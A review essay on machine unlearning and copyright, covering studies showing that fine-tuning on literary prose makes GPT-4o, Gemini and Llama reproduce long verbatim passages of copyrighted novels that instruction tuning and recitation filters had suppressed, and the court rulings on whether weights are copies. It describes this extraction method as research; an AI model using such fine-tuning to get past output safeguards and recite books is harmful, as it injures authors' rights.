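In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a related failure in text derived from a book. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a collection that included a fantasy novel published after the model's original training, used NPO to make the model forget the novel, and then tested it on fan fiction about the same world. The test uses a text's least predictable words to estimate whether the text was in the training data. Fan-fiction sentences appeared less forgotten the further they were from the novel's sentences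 in the model's internal representation.

Jia and colleagues then automated the search for such cases. Their program fine-tunes a model on the forget set and repeatedly rephrases each sentence to move it away from the original. It keeps a rephrased sentence only if it is fluent and the fine-tuning made it more likely, which suggests that its content can be learned from the forget set. They applied this to three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods, and compared seven measures of forgetting. In 61.1 per cent of cases, a measure's average differed between the forget set and the derived sentences by more than half a standard deviation, usually because the derived sentences seemed less forgotten. The program searches for difficult sentences, so this figure isn't the failure rate for ordinary requests.

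Whether it is a failure depends on the purpose. Jia and colleagues want unlearning to remove everything a model derived from a book, and give authorial style as an example of what a regulator might require a developer to remove. A developer who wants new stories in the same style needs the model to keep some of that. Fan fiction borrows a novel's characters as well as its style, and you can't tell from a score based on probability which of the two the model has kept.

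Further training is a harsher test of unlearning than rewording a question. In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, or on other text, and check whether it recovers passages that weren't in the new data. A quick recovery suggests that unlearning had only suppressed them. This could matter legally because, as Scharrenberg and Sun recount, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that memorising song lyrics in a model's weights is itself a reproduction. A publisher might therefore object to a model that could still recover its book, even if the model never recites it.

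Unrelated changes to a model can also partly restore what was erased. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes experiments that erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from small models and then erased other, unrelated facts. In one model with half a billion parameters, the first erasure raised the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact from 0.05 to 8.91 nats, and two more erasures lowered it to 4.85. The fact was still much less accessible than at the start, and single facts may behave differently from novels. But the loss fell without anyone trying to restore the fact, so a developer who has shown that a book is gone would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

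## Fine-tuning on an author's books: imitation and verbatim recall

Fine-tuning on a novelist's books can improve a model's imitations, but it can also make the model reproduce text that earlier training had suppressed. Two studies used very similar training. In one, readers preferred the model's imitations, which contained little copied text, to those of trained writers. In the other, researchers recovered long passages of copyrighted books. Jane Ginsburg, of Columbia Law School, and Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, worked on both.

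### Imitations that readers preferred to human ones

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each task described the content of a real passage by the author and asked for a version of it in up to 450 words. The writers also received 20 samples of the author's work and a description of its style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material.

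The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. Each copy learned to turn a plain description of an excerpt into the excerpt. The training data excluded the passages on which the writing tasks were based.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then compared a human version with a machine version, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers chose the better-written version and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to the author's real passage. The table shows how often they chose the machine version.

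| Readers and question | Prompted models (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers, quality | 27 | 58 |
| General readers, style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers, quality | 57 | 70 |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than probabilities do. For trained writers judging style after fine-tuning, the odds ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the machine's version (0.74/0.26, or about 2.8) divided by the odds of choosing the human's (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35). The table's figures for the prompted models come from applying the same relationship to their odds ratios.

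Fine-tuning improved the imitations. It also removed many of the clichés common in machine prose, and a leading AI detector flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted models'. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so all 2,160 judgements of their style are based on just 30 excerpts. These models had also trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers worked from 20 samples.

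Chakrabarty and colleagues report that none of the 30 excerpts repeated the training data verbatim. The excerpts' ROUGE-L scores against the authors' own text ranged from 0.16 to 0.23. The plain descriptions of book excerpts in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* averaged 0.19 against the excerpts they described, so the imitations shared about as much wording with the originals as a summary would. These scores rule out wholesale copying but not a single copied sentence, because twenty copied words in a 450-word excerpt would raise the score by at most about 0.04.

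### Book memorisation coverage

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand descriptions into passages, then gave it descriptions of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of these books were in the fine-tuning data, and the models did not receive the excerpts themselves.

The main measure is book memorisation coverage, written bmc@k:

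bmc@k = (words of the book inside at least one matching run) / (all words in the book).

A matching run is a series of at least *k* consecutive words that appears in both the book and an output. The researchers set *k* to 5 and excluded runs that were already in the description. They collected 100 outputs for each excerpt, compared every output with the whole book, and counted a word in the book as covered if it was part of a matching run in any output.

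Suppose the book consists only of the sentence about the widow Harl's nine clocks. An output about her cats contains "the widow Harl kept nine", which covers the first five words. The pastiche about the ferryman's umbrellas contains "and not one of them", which covers five more. Coverage is now 10 of 15 words, or 67 per cent, although neither output copies more than five words in a row and the pastiche is about a different subject.

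Unmodified GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4 per cent, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. The researchers then fine-tuned the three models on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Average coverage rose to 48.5 per cent, and the longest run in a single output was over 460 words. They also ran a test in which the training and test books were instead by the same author. Average coverage on those 30 other test books, none of which were used in training, was 35.2 per cent.

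The two sets of test books are different, so this doesn't mean that fine-tuning on Murakami's novels makes a model recall more text than fine-tuning on an author's own books. The 51 include many bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and coverage across the test books was strongly correlated with the number of Goodreads ratings, a measure of popularity (rank correlation 0.70).

### Short matches and long passages

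Most of the coverage consists of short runs. In the tests on other authors' books, 77 per cent of covered words were in runs of five to nine words, 12 per cent in runs of 10 to 19, 6 per cent in runs of 20 to 49, and 6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. Runs of at least 50 words therefore covered only about 3 per cent of the text on average, compared with about 0.6 per cent when the training and test books had the same author.

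The average also combines very different books, as these results for GPT-4o show. The last two columns describe the model after fine-tuning.

| Book | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) | Longest run in one output (words) | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 91.9 | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8 | 79.2 | 467 | 485 |
| *Life of Pi* | 4.9 | 52.5 | 310 | 281 |
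| *The Client* | 7.7 | 47.2 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2 | 43.0 | 17 | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 25.4 | 15 | 0 |

John Grisham's *The Client* has nearly average coverage, but no output repeated more than 20 consecutive words of it. *Life of Pi* has only slightly higher coverage, yet the model reproduced a 310-word passage from it. Coverage alone doesn't show how long the copied passages are, which matters a great deal for copyright.

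Some of the short runs would occur without memorisation. To estimate how many, the researchers compared books with outputs written for unrelated books and found an average coverage of 11.1 per cent. That is higher than unmodified GPT-4o's score on the right books, probably because fine-tuned models write more like novelists and so use more phrases common in novels. The rise from 7.4 to 48.5 per cent therefore overstates how much memorised text the models reproduced.

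Even 11.1 per cent may be too low a baseline. An output that describes a book's scene and characters in a similar style should share more phrases with the book than an output about something else. Researchers could measure this effect with novels published after the models' training ended. If coverage of those novels were around 40 per cent, the scores for *The Client* and *The Love Hypothesis* would be little or no evidence of memorisation.

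The long passages don't have this problem, since no model would write 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* by chance. The text probably didn't come from the descriptions either. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between a description and its excerpt was almost unrelated to how much text the model reproduced, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

Pooling 100 outputs is a fair way to investigate what the weights contain, because any output can reveal a memorised passage, but it is much less useful for judging what a user would receive. Someone without the book couldn't tell which short runs were genuine or put them in order. For *The Hunger Games*, the pooled outputs covered an unbroken stretch of 3,761 words, about eight times the longest run in any single output.

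### Why the choice of training text matters

To check whether these results depended on something Murakami's novels share with the test books, the researchers repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Coverage of each test book differed by only 3 per cent on average from the Murakami results, so the amount recovered depended mainly on the test book.

The experiments also included training text that raised no copyright concerns. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels made models reproduce about as much of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. For GPT-4o, the Murakami training had produced 72 per cent coverage and a longest run of 425 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

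The researchers conclude that the effect depends on overlap with pretraining data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data and the machine-written stories are not, so training on Woolf could reactivate what the model learned from books in general. But the two sets of text also differ in style. Training on machine-written prose may make a model less likely to produce a human novelist's sentences, whether or not the training stories were in its pretraining data.

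Fine-tuning on new fiction by human writers would separate these explanations, because it is literary prose the model has never seen. If the model then recalled as much text as it did after fine-tuning on Woolf, the recall would not depend on overlap with the pretraining data. The existing comparison also used only one test book.

### One model at three stages

Most commercial developers don't release the weights their models had before they were trained as assistants. Meta did release them for Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could test three versions of the model on the same books.

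Coverage reached 92.0 per cent in the base model, which had only been pretrained. In the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained to act as an assistant, it was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book. After the researchers fine-tuned that version on Murakami's novels, coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Two French novels showed the same pattern, even though the fine-tuning text was in English.

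This is the study's best evidence that the text was in the weights throughout. Fine-tuning on Murakami couldn't have taught the model another novelist's sentences, so they must have survived instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version's lower score reflects what the model tended to write, so a developer who tested only that version would have greatly underestimated what it stored.

Fine-tuning isn't the only way to recover such text: in 2026, other researchers also extracted copyrighted books from deployed commercial models.

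### How both findings can hold

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both fine-tuned GPT-4o to expand descriptions into literary prose and tested it on descriptions of passages left out of the fine-tuning. They differed mainly in how many outputs they examined and what they counted as copying.

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked one output from each of 30 models, which is too few to find rare copies, while *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used 100 outputs for every excerpt of every book. An output with a few matching runs of six words would also raise coverage but still have a low ROUGE-L score.

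A fine-tuned model may usually write new prose in an author's style and occasionally reproduce a passage verbatim. The coverage figures don't show how often it does this, because they combine all the outputs. A developer would learn more from the share of individual outputs that contain at least 50 consecutive words of a book, reported separately for each book.

It also isn't clear how much the good imitations depend on memorised text. Han Kang and Atwood appear in both studies, and GPT-4o's longest run from *Human Acts* was 15 words, compared with 425 from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Researchers could check whether readers preferred imitations of heavily memorised authors to those of less memorised ones. If readers liked both equally, that would suggest that a model can imitate a style without being able to recite the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relationship between readers' preferences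 and the amount of fine-tuning text, which is different from the amount the model memorised.

Every description in both studies was based on an existing passage, so neither tested subjects the author never wrote about, such as the sea novelist's inland bank. Copying should be rarer on such subjects, but it might not disappear. Of the runs over 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced, 40 per cent came from a part of the book other than the one described, often a part with similar content. One excerpt of Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different descriptions. A user who asks for a new quarrel between two sisters could therefore receive part of one from the author's books without recognising it.

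### Suppressing text and removing it

These results cast doubt on methods such as ParaPO and CopyShield, which train a model not to recite text but leave the text in its weights. Llama's ordinary instruction tuning is a different kind of training, so its failure doesn't prove theirs would fail. But a user who wants a particular author's style has good reason to do the kind of training that brings text back. EDITORS, which suppresses content while an adapter learns a style, also leaves the base model's memorized text in place.

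The choice of fine-tuning text also affects tests of suppression methods. A developer who fine-tuned only on machine-written stories would recover almost no memorized text, so the method would look robust. A better test would fine-tune on literary prose and report long verbatim runs separately from total coverage.

A relearning test of unlearning needs a comparison model that never trained on the book. If, after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model produces long passages from the book that the comparison model doesn't, those passages must have survived the unlearning.

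Keeping a book out of the training data is harder than deleting one file. The researchers searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest runs of text from each book. On average, 61 per cent of the runs were missing from both collections in an exact-match search, but only 26 per cent were missing when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, so much of the text was on the web in slightly altered form. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books, and think the models probably trained on complete copies.

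Fine-tuning doesn't change a filter on a hosted model, which gives the filter one advantage over suppression. After fine-tuning, Gemini's recitation stop still blocked some answers, which lowered several of the model's coverage scores. But the fine-tuned model still produced a run of 413 words from *Divergent*.

### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model can produce most of a book, its weights might count as a copy of the book. This matters partly because copyright law is territorial. A British court might have no jurisdiction over training in the United States, but it could hear a case about an infringing copy distributed in Britain.

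Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They consider this the most likely result under current American law, but an unsatisfying one as policy. American courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but they haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. (Lemley previously represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including two discussed below.)

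The functional test would produce odd results for Llama 3.1 405B. The base model might count as containing a copy of a novel because the novel is easy to extract, while the instruction-tuned version might not. If someone then fine-tuned that version on Murakami and the novel became easy to extract again, the legal status of the weights would have changed twice, although they held the memorised text throughout. Courts would also have to decide whether extraction that requires fine-tuning is "straightforward". It takes more work than typing a request, but companies sell fine-tuning as a routine service.

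Courts in Germany and England have so far reached opposite conclusions. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights organisation, the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store pictures and music without preserving every detail. The court treated memorisation in the model as a reproduction, separate from any copying in the outputs.

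In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store its training images and was not an infringing copy. Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The evidence may partly explain why the UK and German rulings differ. Researchers have extracted some works from some models, and the German cases concerned specific songs that the systems could reproduce.

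The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, which concerns Google's Gemini and news articles. McDermott (2026), in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*, reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in early November 2026. He suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, and liability for responses is a separate question from whether the model's weights are a copy.

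### Safeguards in American fair-use cases

Even if weights are a copy, making that copy could be fair use in the United States. In 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a key factor in both decisions was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. The judge in *Bartz* refused to excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies, and the company later settled. Meta won summary judgment in *Kadrey*, but the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

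Safeguards mattered in an older case, a 2015 federal appeals court ruling that Google Books was fair use. Google Books stores full scans but displays only short snippets. The authors who sued argued that hackers might steal the scans, but the court found Google's security "impressive" and the risk hypothetical. It also warned that even a valuable new use could harm a book's market if it exposed enough of the text to compete with the original.

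The U.S. Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to generative AI in its May 2025 report. One fair-use factor is how much of a work the defendant copied. In the Office's view, copying a whole work for training counts less against a developer whose safeguards effectively limit what the model can output.

Fine-tuning weakens a developer's claim to have such safeguards, especially if the developer sells fine-tuning to the public. A court could still distinguish a model that reproduces a book for any user from one that does so only after a customer retrains it. It might also give weight to output filters that work after fine-tuning. But a safeguard that a court has approved may become inadequate once researchers find a way around it, so one favourable ruling may not settle the matter permanently.

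Removing every memorised passage would not necessarily win a fair-use case either, because imitation can, in the Copyright Office's view, harm the market. The judge in *Kadrey* accepted that a flood of competing machine-written books could count as harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one author's works to imitate that author should not be fair use. They estimate a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model and generate 100,000 words, against $25,000 to hire one of their human writers to write that much. The $81 doesn't include the editing needed to turn the output into a publishable novel, and blind comparisons of short excerpts don't show what people would buy.
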